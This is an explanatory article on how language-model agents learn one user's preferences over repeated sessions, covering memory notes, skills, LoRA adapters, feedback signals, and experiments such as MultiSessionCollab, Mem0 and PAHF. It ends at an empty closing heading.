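# How deployed language-model agents learn an individual user's preferences over repeated sessions

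## What adapting to one user involves and how its speed is counted

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out tasks for a person, often with tools such as files, a command shell or a web browser. An agent is personalized when it learns to act and write the way one person wants, without that person having to repeat their preferences each time. The agent can keep notes about the user or write and revise its own procedures, or its operator can retrain the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) while the person keeps using it. Most experiments on how well and how fast these approaches work date from 2025 and 2026, and most use other language models in place of human users.

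A preference is a lasting wish about how the agent should work, such as "always keep it short", whereas "shorten this paragraph" is a single task. For example, a user might want short answers without bullet points, and a backup before the agent changes any file. The style preference applies to every response. The backup preference matters only when the agent changes a file, but ignoring it even once can lose the user a day's work.

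### Why each session starts from nothing

*AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes language models as "natively stateless", meaning that each run of the model is independent of the one before. Training sets the model's weights, and nothing a user types afterwards changes them. The model has access to a conversation only through its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. The surrounding program sends the whole conversation again with every new message, so the model appears to remember earlier messages within a session. A session is one continuous piece of work, and when it ends the program clears the window. If a user complains about bullet points on Monday, the agent can stop using them for the rest of that session, but it will use them again in a new session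 on Tuesday.

The system has to select what is worth carrying over between sessions, even though some context windows now hold up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect Anthropic calls context rot, and the user pays for every token.

### A note, a skill or changed weights

The simplest store is a memory note. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds in Claude Code, its coding agent. The user writes one kind, a file of instructions, and the agent writes the other, notes based on the user's corrections. After Monday's complaint, the agent might write "Short answers in prose, no bullet points. Copy a file before changing it." The program loads the opening of the notes file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, at the start of each later conversation, so the note takes effect from the next session.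 The file is plain text, and the user can read and edit it.

A note adds a few tokens to the input each time it is used. In September 2026 Anthropic (2026) charged $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, and $0.25 per million for text that its servers had already processed and cached. The example note is about 25 tokens long, so it costs almost nothing. A full 25-kilobyte file is roughly 6,000 tokens, which cost six cents on first reading and 0.15 cents at each later step. The bigger problem with long instruction files is probably that agents follow them less reliably, as Anthropic warns. Even a short note doesn't guarantee that the agent will comply. For anything that must happen every time, Anthropic recommends a hook, a command that the surrounding program runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides. For backups, a hook may well be better than any form of learning.

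A skill is a reusable written procedure. Agent Skills' *What are skills* describes the format as a folder with a text file that contains a name, a description of when to use the skill, and the instructions. The folder can also hold scripts. Only the name and description enter the context at startup, and the agent reads the rest when a task matches the description. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains that a skill can therefore hold far more material than fits in the context window. The backup wish fits this format well. A skill described as "use before editing, moving or deleting files" could include a script that copies the file, checks the copy and only then allows the edit. The skill takes effect the next time the agent loads it, and the user can read, edit or delete it like any other file.

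According to the software company Solace, each skill always takes up about 100 tokens, and its full text adds more only when the agent calls for it. That is four times the length of the example note, so a skill saves tokens only when the procedure is long, not when the preference fits on one line. The preference about bullet points is also a poor fit because "answering" is hardly a kind of task that a description can pick out. *AutoSkill* (2026) nevertheless uses skills for such preferences, including house writing conventions and a dislike of technical wording. Its method turns preferences that users keep repeating into skills and inserts the relevant ones into later requests, without retraining.

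Training on a user's preferences slightly changes many of the model's weights, making short prose answers, or a copy command before an edit, more probable. The change takes effect once the training run has finished and the operator has loaded the result. It then affects every response and takes up no room in the context window. The user cannot read it, because the weights don't store preferences as sentences. If the operator keeps the change separate from the base model, the user can have all of it removed, but not just the part about bullet points. The operator has to train, store and serve a separate set of weights for each person.

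In their survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider memory inside the model less suitable for long-term personalization because its capacity is limited and updating it is difficult and depends on retraining. They think external memory is especially helpful for users with little data. Liang and colleagues add the risk of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of older abilities during new training. These are general judgments from surveys, and only experiments that train a model during use can test them.

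### What the user gives the agent to learn from

A stated wish ("never use bullet points") needs the least interpretation, but Xu and colleagues note that such statements are sparse. The agent can also ask, and the answer to a good question is nearly as clear, but in practice agents seldom ask. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of almost 18,000 sessions between real open-source developers and coding agents, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

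Corrections are far more common. In the same sessions, the developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its output in 45.7%. A language model labelled the pushback, after the researchers had checked it against human labels. The rate may not hold for other people, because these developers had all chosen to publish their logs. Much of the pushback also concerns only the task, such as a report that the code crashes, and reveals little about how the developer likes to work.

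Interpreting a correction is harder than detecting one. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates coding-agent users from recorded sessions, counts a message as pushback if the user corrects, rejects, interrupts or redirects the agent, but not if the user moves on or adds information the agent could not have had. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, classifies users' messages as positive, neutral or negative. "Shouldn't this handle exceptions?" is negative despite its polite form. "Use session-based authentication instead" is neutral if the user had never named a method, because the agent had done nothing wrong. The neutral label is fair for grading the response, but it discards what the message shows about the user's preferences. When a user first writes "no bullet points, please", the agent has broken no rule, but the message is about the best evidence of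 that preference the agent will ever get.

People also repeat themselves, and Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) counted rephrasing as negative feedback when they labelled the user turns in 109 real chats for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Their other three kinds of negative feedback were pointing out an error, pointing it out with a fix, and asking for missing information. More than half of the later turns in long conversations contained feedback. Praise was rare and could mislead, since users tended to praise models for going along with improper requests. Even people found the feedback hard to classify. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.60 on the detailed labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, chose the right label for 49% of turns.

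*TRACE* (2026) adds repeated questions, abrupt changes of topic and abandoned sessions to the signs of dissatisfaction, and gives the implicit signs less weight than a thumbs-down. The timing of a repetition matters a good deal for learning preferences. A user who rephrases a request within one session may only have been unclear, but one who repeats a correction in a later session has shown that the preference lasts. Anthropic lists such a repeated correction as a reason to write it down.

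A user who edits a draft shows a preference instead of stating it. If the user deletes the bullets and joins the sentences, the agent can compare the two versions. Xu and colleagues call edits a high-fidelity signal, which seems right for prose, but the reasons for edits to code are less clear. In the *SWE-chat* sessions, only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote made it into users' commits. Users deleted 29.8%, and they may have done so because the code was bad, the plan had changed or they disliked the style.

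Silence is the easiest signal to misread. If an agent offers to keep all future backups on the desktop and the user moves on to the next request, the agent may record its own suggestion as the user's preference. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, report that in a collection of real chats, users did not take up 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41.3% only implicitly. They then gave two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, synthetic histories in which the user had ignored a proposal. Of the ignored proposals that these agents kept in memory, between 86% and 100% were stored as confirmed information or as facts about the user.

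### Finding notes and changing weights

Once the notes outgrow what the window can usefully hold, the program has to choose among them, commonly by embedding similarity. A small model turns each note into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program does the same with the new request and then compares the request q with each note n:

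similarity = (q · n) / (|q| × |n|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The program puts the top few notes, say five, into the context. The backup note may rank high for a request to rename a spreadsheet column, because both texts concern changing files. The note about bullet points will rank low for this and nearly every other request, though it applies to all of them. Style preferences therefore belong in the part of memory that always loads. When Chen and colleagues traced the errors of agents that used a retrieval-based memory called A-Mem, they attributed 55% to retrieval, meaning that the evidence was in the store but never reached the agent.

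Operators who adapt a model's weights to one user usually limit how many numbers they train by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small addition called an adapter. Where the model multiplies its input by a large table of numbers W, LoRA uses W + BA instead, with B tall and narrow and A short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. The operator can attach a user's adapter for that user's requests and detach it afterwards.

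Training also needs a target. A model can learn to imitate a right answer if someone supplies one, but users mostly just react to what the agent did. Reinforcement learning can use those reactions. The model produces a response, a person or program assigns it a number (the reward), and the training step makes responses with high rewards more probable. A process reward model assigns rewards to single steps or responses, not just to the finished task. In personalization, it is often a language model that reads the agent's response and the user's next message, then estimates whether the user approved. If the message is "you forgot the backup again", it might give the file edit −1 and not penalize the search before it. If it misreads the user's reaction, training still updates the agent's weights using the wrong reward.

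A raw reward is awkward to use, because 0.6 may be good for a hard request and poor for an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model produce several responses to the same input and scores each against the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model drafts four memory notes after Monday's session. A scorer gives 1 to the draft that records both of the user's wishes, 0.5 to each of two drafts that record one, and 0 to the draft that records neither. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first draft more likely and the last less likely. If all four had scored 0.5, every advantage would be 0 and the group would provide no training signal. *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) trains models this way to write better notes, scoring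 each draft by how fully it covers the user's complaints in the session. A live user normally sees only one response, so in deployment some model has to score the others.

### Ten of what?

Studies measure learning speed in different units. An interaction is one agent response together with the user's reaction to it. The *SWE-chat* logs contain over 229,000 prompts, or about 13 per session. A training sample is one example in a fine-tuning run. A pairwise comparison is one choice between two responses shown side by side. The table assumes that the example user has one session of 13 interactions each working day and has the agent change files in one session out of five.

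| Ten of these | What they ask of the user | Evidence on bullet points | Evidence on backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Two weeks of ordinary work | About 130 responses | About two sessions |
| Interactions | Less than one session | Ten responses | Probably none |
| Training samples | Anything from one correction, reworded ten ways, to ten corrections | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection |
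| Pairwise comparisons | Ten choices, a few minutes | Only if the pairs differ in bullet points | Only if the designer thought of backups |

A user's choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, so ten error-free choices can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of user. That is plenty for matching a user to a known type, but it doesn't help an agent learn a preference that nobody anticipated.

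Total session counts can also mislead. Mehri and colleagues ran 10,000 sessions per agent, but spread them across 100 users and five sets of problems, so each user had 20 sessions on each set. The meaning of "turn" can be unclear too. They cap a session at ten user-agent turns but report average lengths of around 15, which makes sense only if the averages count each message separately.

Sessions to criterion, the number of sessions before the agent passes a stated test, is the measure closest to what a user would want to know. The test might be a whole session in which the user doesn't repeat an earlier request. With a memory note, the agent could pass this test for a preference about bullet points in the second session. A preference about backups might not come up again for a week, and the count restarts if the user's preferences change (preference drift).

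### Simulated users, model judges and the oracle

Following a hundred people through twenty sessions each is slow and expensive, so most researchers use simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person with given preferences. Mehri and colleagues give each simulated user a persona and three preferences drawn at random from a list based on research in psychology and human-computer interaction. The simulated user has a problem to solve and keeps a draft answer, which it updates only when the agent's help is useful and respects its preferences. If the agent violates a preference, the simulated user states that preference explicitly.

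This makes violations easy to count and guarantees the agent clear feedback on each one. As Mehri and colleagues acknowledge, real users may get what they need from an answer in the wrong style, and they may hint at a preference without ever stating it. The simulator also failed to follow its instructions on coding tasks, so the researchers left those tasks out. Learning speeds measured this way are probably close to a best case, at least in how clear the feedback is.

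A simple program can check whether an agent followed some preferences, by counting words, searching for bullet characters, or confirming that a copy existed before the edit. Whether an answer was short enough for a particular user is a matter of judgement, so researchers use a model judge, a language model that scores the response against the preference. Mehri and colleagues used one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as both simulated user and judge, and in some runs as the agent too. The same mistake can then go undetected in every role. If the model does not treat a numbered list as bullet points, the simulated user will not complain and the judge will not lower the score. Checking the judge against human labels, as Baumann and colleagues did, reduces this risk, though they still warn that language models are not reliable annotators.

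Scores also need reference points. The lower one is usually the same agent without memory, and the upper one is an oracle, the same agent given the user's preferences directly. If a learning agent scores below the oracle, the cause is probably what it learned. The oracle's own errors are failures to act on information it already has, and these can be frequent. In one test by Chen and colleagues, a DeepSeek model was given each proposal and told whether the user had accepted it. To get a matched pair right, the model had to carry out the accepted proposal and ask first about the ignored one. It handled only 43% of pairs correctly, or 73% with reasoning switched on.

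The oracle is not a true upper bound either, although Mehri and colleagues meant theirs as one. They found that agents with memory sometimes beat it, and they attribute this to the agents' notes, which also recorded when a preference applied and what had satisfied it. The oracle's list of preferences left out those details.

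## Memory written after each session: the MultiSessionCollab experiments

The agents that rivalled the oracle in MultiSessionCollab learned about each user by keeping a short set of notes and rewriting it after every session. Mehri and colleagues also trained two small models to write better notes, but these models still stored each user's preferences in the notes, not in their weights.

### How the agent writes and uses its notes

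When a session ends, the agent receives its current notes and the whole conversation. It looks for places where the user asked for a different kind of response, works out which formats or actions would satisfy the user, and then rewrites the notes in full. It may refine, merge or split earlier entries, but it is told not to drop useful information or invent preferences. After the complaint about bullet points, the new version might include "Explain in short paragraphs. This user dislikes numbered steps too."

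At the start of the next session, the program puts all the notes into the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Before each response, another model call reads the notes, without using embeddings, and picks out those relevant to the current request, which the program then repeats to the agent. If this selection misses a relevant note, the agent still has it in the system prompt. Mehri and colleagues report no run without the selection step, so how much it contributes to the benefit is unknown.

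After 20 sessions the notes averaged 216 tokens, about a hundredth of the length of the conversations they summarized (21,748 tokens). When Llama-3.3-70B was given the full conversations instead, it solved 44.1% of medical problems, compared with 45.8% with no history and 50.0% with notes, and it often couldn't hold a coherent conversation. Newer models may handle long histories better. Mehri and colleagues write that the notes also beat transcripts of the last three sessions on every measure, but their figures for logic problems show fewer corrections per session with the transcripts (1.68) than with the notes (1.89), although the agent solved more problems with the notes.

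### A user who refuses to go on

Each simulated user has three preferences from a list of about 20. Many of these come in opposing pairs, such as wanting a blunt tone or a friendly one, or wanting one small step at a time or the whole solution at once. Others set a format, like a limit of three sentences or a one-line summary at the end. The users bring problems from five sets, two in mathematics and one each in logic, general knowledge and medicine. Only the user can see the problem, and their first message describes it vaguely, so the agent has to ask questions before it can help.

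Once the agent starts to answer, the simulated user objects to any response that violates a preference, and may not answer questions or end the session until the agent complies. Each objection uses up one of the ten exchanges allowed per session. Mehri and colleagues count the objections as corrections and score the user's final draft as right or wrong. Llama-3.3-70B plays the user and judges each response.

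Users with preferences reach the right answer less often under this rule. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, users without preferences reached it in 62.3% of sessions, averaged over the five sets, and users with preferences in only 41.8%. An agent may solve problems less well when it has to keep to three sentences, but some of the difference must come from users who refused answers they could have used. The number of corrections is therefore a better measure of what an agent has learned than the success rate.

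### Twenty corrections saved over twenty sessions

Mehri and colleagues compared their notes with Mem0, an existing memory system, using Llama-3.3-70B as the agent. The oracle figures below are averages of their results for the five problem sets.

| Agent's memory | Problems solved | Corrections per session | Messages per session | Corrections over 20 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.78% | 2.98 | 15.96 | 59.6 |
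| Mem0 | 43.27% | 2.19 | 15.06 | 43.8 |
| Session notes | 46.38% | 1.96 | 14.53 | 39.2 |
| Oracle | 46.32% | 1.61 | 14.20 | 32.2 |

Over 20 sessions, the notes saved a user about 20 corrections and Mem0 saved about 16, a modest difference. The gap is wider in problems solved, where the notes added 4.6 percentage points and Mem0 added 1.5. With 10,000 sessions per agent, chance alone would move these percentages by only about half a point, or somewhat more because sessions with the same user resemble each other.

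Even with notes, users had to correct the agent about twice per session. Many of those corrections had little to do with learning, since users still corrected the oracle, which was given the preferences from the start, 1.61 times per session. Knowing the preferences could have prevented 1.37 of the original 2.98 corrections, and the notes prevented 1.02, about three quarters of that. Having no notes in the first session does not explain most of the remaining gap, because one uninformed session in 20 would add only about 0.07 corrections to the average.

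The claim that learned memory rivals the oracle holds for problems solved, where the two averages are practically equal. Learned memory solved more problems than the oracle on only one of the five problem sets, the harder mathematics problems. The oracle did better on corrections in all five sets.

To see how quickly the agents learned, Mehri and colleagues plotted the difference between agents with and without notes at each of the 20 sessions. Corrections and conversation length improved fastest in the first five sessions and levelled off over the last ten. The number of problems solved rose more erratically, and in some sessions the notes made almost no difference to it.

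Five sessions is rather slow for three preferences, because a user whose agent has no memory makes about three corrections in a single session. Some preferences may not come up at first. A wish for a closing summary, for example, matters only when the conversation is ending. The agent also has to find out what satisfies each preference, which can take several tries. Mehri and colleagues don't report sessions to criterion. Users averaged nearly two corrections per session, so sessions without any were probably uncommon, even for users whose agent had kept notes for weeks.

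### Why Mem0's notes held facts

Mem0 writes to its store after every exchange rather than at the end of the session. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, in which a language model reads the latest pair of messages, along with a summary of the conversation and the ten messages before the pair, and extracts candidate facts. For each fact, the program finds the ten most similar memories by comparing embeddings. The model then decides whether to add the fact, use it to update an existing memory, delete a memory it contradicts, or do nothing. Later, the program retrieves the stored facts most similar to the user's request and places them in the agent's context.

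Chhikara and colleagues built Mem0 to answer questions about past conversations, and it does that well. They tested it on ten long conversations with about 200 questions each. Mem0 answered 66.9% correctly, as graded by a language model, while reading about 1,800 tokens per question. A model that read the whole conversation, about 26,000 tokens, answered 72.9% correctly.

Mem0's extraction prompt, which *ElasticMem* (2026) reproduces, gives the model the role of "Personal Information Organizer". Preferences come first on its list of things to save, but the list also includes names, travel plans and dietary restrictions, and the worked example records that John is a software engineer. A model with these instructions will readily save that a user is vegetarian, but it is less likely to treat "that was too long" as a lasting fact about the user. The reflection prompt in MultiSessionCollab targets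 exactly such remarks, so some of the advantage over Mem0 may come from the prompt rather than from the timing or structure of the memory.

Mehri and colleagues give an example from each store. Mem0 had saved a sentence from one of the agent's own answers about the importance of checking how well communication with parents was working. The session notes recorded that the user liked a narrative style and several possible approaches to a problem. Only the session notes are useful when the next problem is about something else.

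Retrieval also causes trouble. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, examined what agents had in their context just before they had to act on a preference. With Mem0 and two other retrieval systems, the context contained an applicable preference in only 7 of 334 cases. With a notes file that the agent read in full, it did in 60 of 111. In two decisions the researchers traced in detail, every system had stored the relevant preference, but none of the three retrieval systems retrieved it. In one case, the user had objected to an unrequested reminder from the agent, and a search of the raw messages returned the reminder but not the objection.

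The MultiSessionCollab comparison dates from January 2026, and Mem0 has changed since. *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (Mem0, 2026) describes an April version that adds facts but never updates or deletes them. Mem0 reports that recall of preferences rose from 76.7% to 96.7% on a question-answering test. The new version also gives the agent's statements the same weight as the user's, which helps with questions such as when a flight leaves but could produce more notes like the one about parents. If a user's preference changes, both the old and the new one stay in the store, and the agent has to work out which is current.

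### Training small models to reflect

Memory helps only if the model can write good notes. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, at first solved 35.2% of problems with memory and 36.2% without, and its users made only one fewer correction over 20 sessions. The larger gpt-oss-20b improved overall with memory, but on medical questions its users had to correct it more often, 3.76 times per session compared with 3.26 without memory.

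Mehri and colleagues therefore trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to write reflections, using conversations with another 100 simulated users. The models first learned from example reflections. Reinforcement learning with GRPO followed, in which the model wrote eight reflections on the same conversation and a judge model scored each from 0 to 3. The judge compared each reflection with the messages in which the user had enforced a preference and with a reference reflection. It gave the top score if the reflection covered every preference, offered usable guidance and invented nothing. A smaller requirement concerned the layout:

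reward = coverage score + format score

After training, Qwen-2.5-7B solved 39.6% of problems and needed 2.01 corrections per session, or about 13 fewer over 20 sessions. Llama-3.1-8B needed 1.85 corrections per session, down from 2.11 with notes written before training. These results support the view that poor reflections were limiting the small models. They don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because Mehri and colleagues report no results for models trained only on the examples. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was the agent in the training conversations, so some of the gain may come from imitating a much larger model.

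The training also tended to weaken models' other abilities, such as responding well to the user, and made their outputs too long, so the researchers had to choose the training settings carefully. An operator would need to train the model only once, though, because it learns note-taking as a general skill and can serve any number of users with the same weights.

### Nineteen people, three sessions

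Mehri and colleagues also tested their agent on 19 volunteers from their university, including students and software engineers. Each volunteer completed three sessions on coding tasks and three on a mix of writing, mathematics and coding, once with memory and once without. The twelve sessions took about an hour and a half in total. The researchers told the volunteers which preferences to enforce, such as pseudocode before code, and the volunteers could add their own. The study therefore shows how real people reacted to the agent, but mostly while they were enforcing preferences that were not their own.

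In the first coding session, the median conversation took 8 turns with or without memory. By the third, it took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. On the mixed tasks, the median fell from 6 to 4 with memory, and began and ended at 8 without memory.

The volunteers also rated how well the agent followed their preferences. A 3 meant that it followed all of them once the volunteer had stated them, a 4 that it followed some unprompted, and a 5 that it followed all of them unprompted. The median was 3 in every first session and stayed there without memory. With memory, it rose to 4 in the second session, and in the third it reached 5 on the mixed tasks but stayed at 4 on coding. So on the mixed tasks, at least half of the volunteers felt that the agent had learned all their preferences after two sessions, which is the closest these experiments come to measuring sessions to criterion. The simulations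 suggest much slower learning, but the volunteers were rating their own impressions, minutes after stating the preferences.

Satisfaction fell when the agent had no memory. On coding tasks, the average dropped from 3.79 to 2.63 out of 5, while with memory it rose only from 3.42 to 3.89. Much of the final gap therefore came from people getting tired of repeating themselves to the agent without memory. The study may exaggerate that irritation, because it required them to enforce the same preferences every few minutes.

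Some volunteers complained that the agent felt less personal when the tasks changed from one field to another. However, the average rating for following preferences was higher in the last mixed session (4.47) than in the last coding session (3.89), though the coding preferences were more numerous and more specific. Volunteers also found that restating a preference during a session worked better than relying on what the agent had learned.

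### When nobody states the preference

The most serious limit of the simulations is that the user always names the preference the agent has just violated. In a session without memory, about three of the user's roughly eight messages do this. Real users give such feedback less often. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from a large collection of real chats. It found that 82% contained no explicit feedback on the previous response, 17% were negative, which includes reports of plain errors, and 1% were positive. A real user may take many sessions to reveal what the simulated user states in the first. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) tested a later system, VARS, on the same benchmark, so its results have the same limit.

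Simulated users are often unrealistic in the opposite way, by objecting too little. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out customer-service tasks with an agent and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators gave complete information early, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course without objecting, where people would object. Mehri and colleagues avoided this by instructing their simulated user to object every time.

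Results differ on how much harder it is to learn preferences from hints than from explicit statements. In *HorizonBench* (2026), accuracy fell only from 27.9% with explicit preferences to 26.4% with implicit ones, though it was already so low that it had little room to fall. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports a clear decline, steepest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

Li and colleagues ran the experiment closest to MultiSessionCollab in which users don't state their preferences. Their four simulated users, modelled on television characters, react to what the agent does but never name the setting they want. Over 99 sessions, most preferences come up three times. The agent then has to choose the right setting, such as whether to ask before acting, and a program checks the choice. Random choices would be right 45.2% of the time. Agents without memory were right 49.6% of the time, agents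 with Mem0 50.0%, and agents that read a notes file in full 59.2%. Agents that were given the preference directly were right about 99% of the time.

The notes file therefore closed about a fifth of the gap between no memory and full knowledge, while the session notes in MultiSessionCollab closed three quarters of it. The two measures differ, and in Li and colleagues' test the program condensed conversations into the file only when the context grew too long, not after every session. Still, the difference is large, and the agents in Li and colleagues' test ran on much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The file also caused a problem similar to the volunteers' complaint about changing tasks. When a user wanted different things at work and in private, agents with the file got both right in only 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% without memory, because they often applied a preference from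 one setting in the other.

Inferring preferences from what users do can reduce the dependence on stated corrections. PREFINE, the method in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026), also updates its memory after each session. A model proposes a preference that would explain the actions in the latest session, and PREFINE keeps it only if it also fits the record of earlier sessions.

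## Asking first and accepting correction afterwards: the PAHF experiments

An agent that learns only from complaints has to make each mistake at least once, which is tolerable if the mistake concerns bullet points but not if it is a missing backup. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Princeton therefore let the agent ask before it acts as well as accept correction afterwards. Their method, PAHF, keeps notes on each user, as the agents in MultiSessionCollab did. They also changed their simulated users' preferences partway through, to test whether the agent could unlearn what it had stored.

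### One drink order over three days

When a request arrives, the program retrieves the most similar notes by comparing embeddings, and a model condenses them to what matters for the task. If the request is still ambiguous, the agent asks the user one question and stores the answer before acting. If it then acts wrongly, the user corrects it. A model checks whether the correction contains anything personal ("thank you" does not) and, if so, shortens it to a note. If an existing note is similar enough, the model merges the two, and the merged text replaces the old note. Otherwise the program adds the new note.

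Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a user called Kate. On the first day, Kate asks for a favourite drink. The agent's memory is empty, so it asks which one, stores the answer (Coke) and brings it. On the second day, Kate is sleepy, and the agent brings Coke again. Kate explains a preference for tea when sleepy, and the agent records the exception. On the third day, the agent brings tea, but Kate has switched to coffee and corrects it again.

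Asking helped only on the first day. On the other two days, the agent had a note that seemed to answer the question, so it had no reason to ask.

### Six errors in a hundred rounds

Liang and colleagues derive a limit on the number of errors for an idealized version of this loop. It runs for T rounds, each with one request and one action, and the user's preferences change at most K times. A round is ambiguous if the best guess based on everything the agent knows has at least a fixed probability ε₀ of being wrong. A fraction γ of the rounds are ambiguous, and in each of these the agent may ask up to k questions with m possible answers each. Only wrong actions count as errors, so asking questions does not add to the total.

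One proposition shows why the agent needs corrections when preferences change. Suppose that no round looks ambiguous and that the user switches from Coke to tea once, at a random point in T rounds. An agent that ignores corrections can't tell when the switch happened. In round t, Coke is wrong with probability t/T and tea with probability (T − t)/T. Even if the agent always picks the drink less likely to be wrong, it should expect about T/4 errors, or 25 in 100 rounds. An agent that updates its notes after the first error makes only that one.

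The other proposition concerns ambiguity and keeps the preferences fixed. An agent that never asks should expect at least ε₀γT errors. With k questions per ambiguous round, the expected number falls to at most γT·m^(−k), because each answer divides the chance of error by m. Adding the errors from both sources gives the overall bound:

expected regret = O(K + γT·m^(−k))

Regret is the number of errors beyond those of an oracle that always knows the current preferences. The oracle makes none, so regret here is simply the number of errors. The O means that the bound holds up to a constant factor. Take that factor as one, and suppose that 40 of 100 rounds are ambiguous (T = 100, γ = 0.4), that the agent asks two questions with three possible answers in each of them (k = 2, m = 3), and that the user changes their mind twice (K = 2):

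2 + 0.4 × 100 × 3^(−2) = 2 + 40/9 ≈ 6.4

With one question per ambiguous round, the limit in the experiments, the agent would make about 15 errors and ask 40 questions. Allowing two questions per ambiguous round would reduce the errors to about six but require up to 80 questions. Five would leave just over two errors, but few users would put up with 200 questions.

The bound depends on strong assumptions. Users must answer truthfully, and every question must be balanced, which here means that any answer cuts the probability of a wrong action to at most 1/m of its previous value. Even a question that narrows nine equally likely actions to three does not meet this requirement for m = 3. It lowers the probability that the best guess is wrong from 8/9 to 2/3, which is a cut of a quarter rather than the required two thirds.

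A correction must also reveal the right action and make the agent's notes accurate until the user's preferences next change. Saying only "Not that one" would not be enough, and a single correction would not be enough if the user had changed their mind about several things at once.

The bound also treats γ as a constant, although each stored answer should make later requests less ambiguous. This decline in ambiguity is most of what a user would call learning. An agent could achieve the same decline through corrections alone, so asking may be less necessary than the proposition suggests.

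### Forty household users and twenty shoppers

The experiments had four phases. In Phase 1, the agent started with an empty memory and went through a set of requests several times, with feedback. Phase 2 tested it on new requests from the same users, without feedback. Phase 3 repeated the Phase 1 requests, but the users' preferences had changed. Phase 4 tested what the agent had learned about the new preferences.

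The 40 household users each made 30 requests per phase, such as asking a robot for a drink or telling it to put something away. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played these users and also served as the agent. Each user had rules in nine areas, with exceptions for situations such as being tired or having guests. Liang and colleagues made the preferences unusual so that the agent could not guess them from common sense.

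Each of the 20 shopping users made 45 requests per phase. The agent had to pick one of three products or buy nothing, and a product was right only if all its features suited the user. GPT-4o played the shopper and answered the agent's questions, while a fixed program judged the purchases and named the feature that was wrong.

| Agent | Household, Phase 2 | Household, Phase 4 | Shopping, Phase 2 | Shopping, Phase 4 |
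|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Accepts correction only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In their discussion, Liang and colleagues give the household figures of 67.9% and 70.5% as Phase 4 results, but their table and the project page for *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* list them under Phase 2.

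Most of the success came from corrections. Letting the agent ask questions as well raised the scores by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. Liang and colleagues repeated the tests with GPT-4.1 as the agent, with GPT-4.1 as the user and with a different note store. Questions added less than three points in 13 of all 16 comparisons. Using GPT-4.1 as the agent improved the household results far more than adding questions did, raising the correction-only agent's Phase 2 score to 81.3%.

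These tests understate the value of asking, though, because they measure only what the memory contains at the end. During Phase 1, the agents that could ask made fewer errors from the first pass on. If an error means a lost file, avoiding it matters more than gaining a point or two in a later test.

The shopping scores before the change were low, probably because the agent could ask only one question about a product with several features, and each correction covered only one feature. All three agents with memory scored far higher in Phase 4. The new preferences may have been easier to learn, so the rise is not evidence that agents adapt to a change better than they learn from scratch.

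Learning was not especially fast in either experiment. The agents made several passes over the same requests, and each pass took 30 or 45 interactions per user. A real user would have to repeat each request to give the agent that much practice.

### Why the agent that only asked fell behind

After the household preferences changed, the agent that only asked questions before acting succeeded in 35.7% of cases, compared with 44.8% for the agent without memory. Its notes were out of date but still covered what it would otherwise have asked about, so it rarely asked anything in Phase 3 and had no other way to find out that it was wrong.

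In this experiment, though not necessarily in others, an agent that followed its old notes was wrong more often than one that guessed, because Liang and colleagues had reversed the users' preferences. A user called Alex, for example, at first wanted herbal tea when drowsy and later wanted an energy drink. Guessing also became easier after the reversal. The agent without memory improved from 32.3% to 44.8%, presumably because the opposite of an unusual preference is often an ordinary one.

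In the shopping experiment, the researchers reshuffled the preferences at random rather than reversing them, and the agent that only asked scored 56.0%, about twice the score of the agent without memory. The household result is therefore close to a worst case, since few people reverse all their preferences at once.

The simulated users were also unusually explicit when their preferences changed. One told the agent, "I changed my previous preference for herbal tea, but now I prefer coffee." A real user might just say "coffee, please", which could mean a new preference or just what they wanted that afternoon.

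### When a question is worth asking

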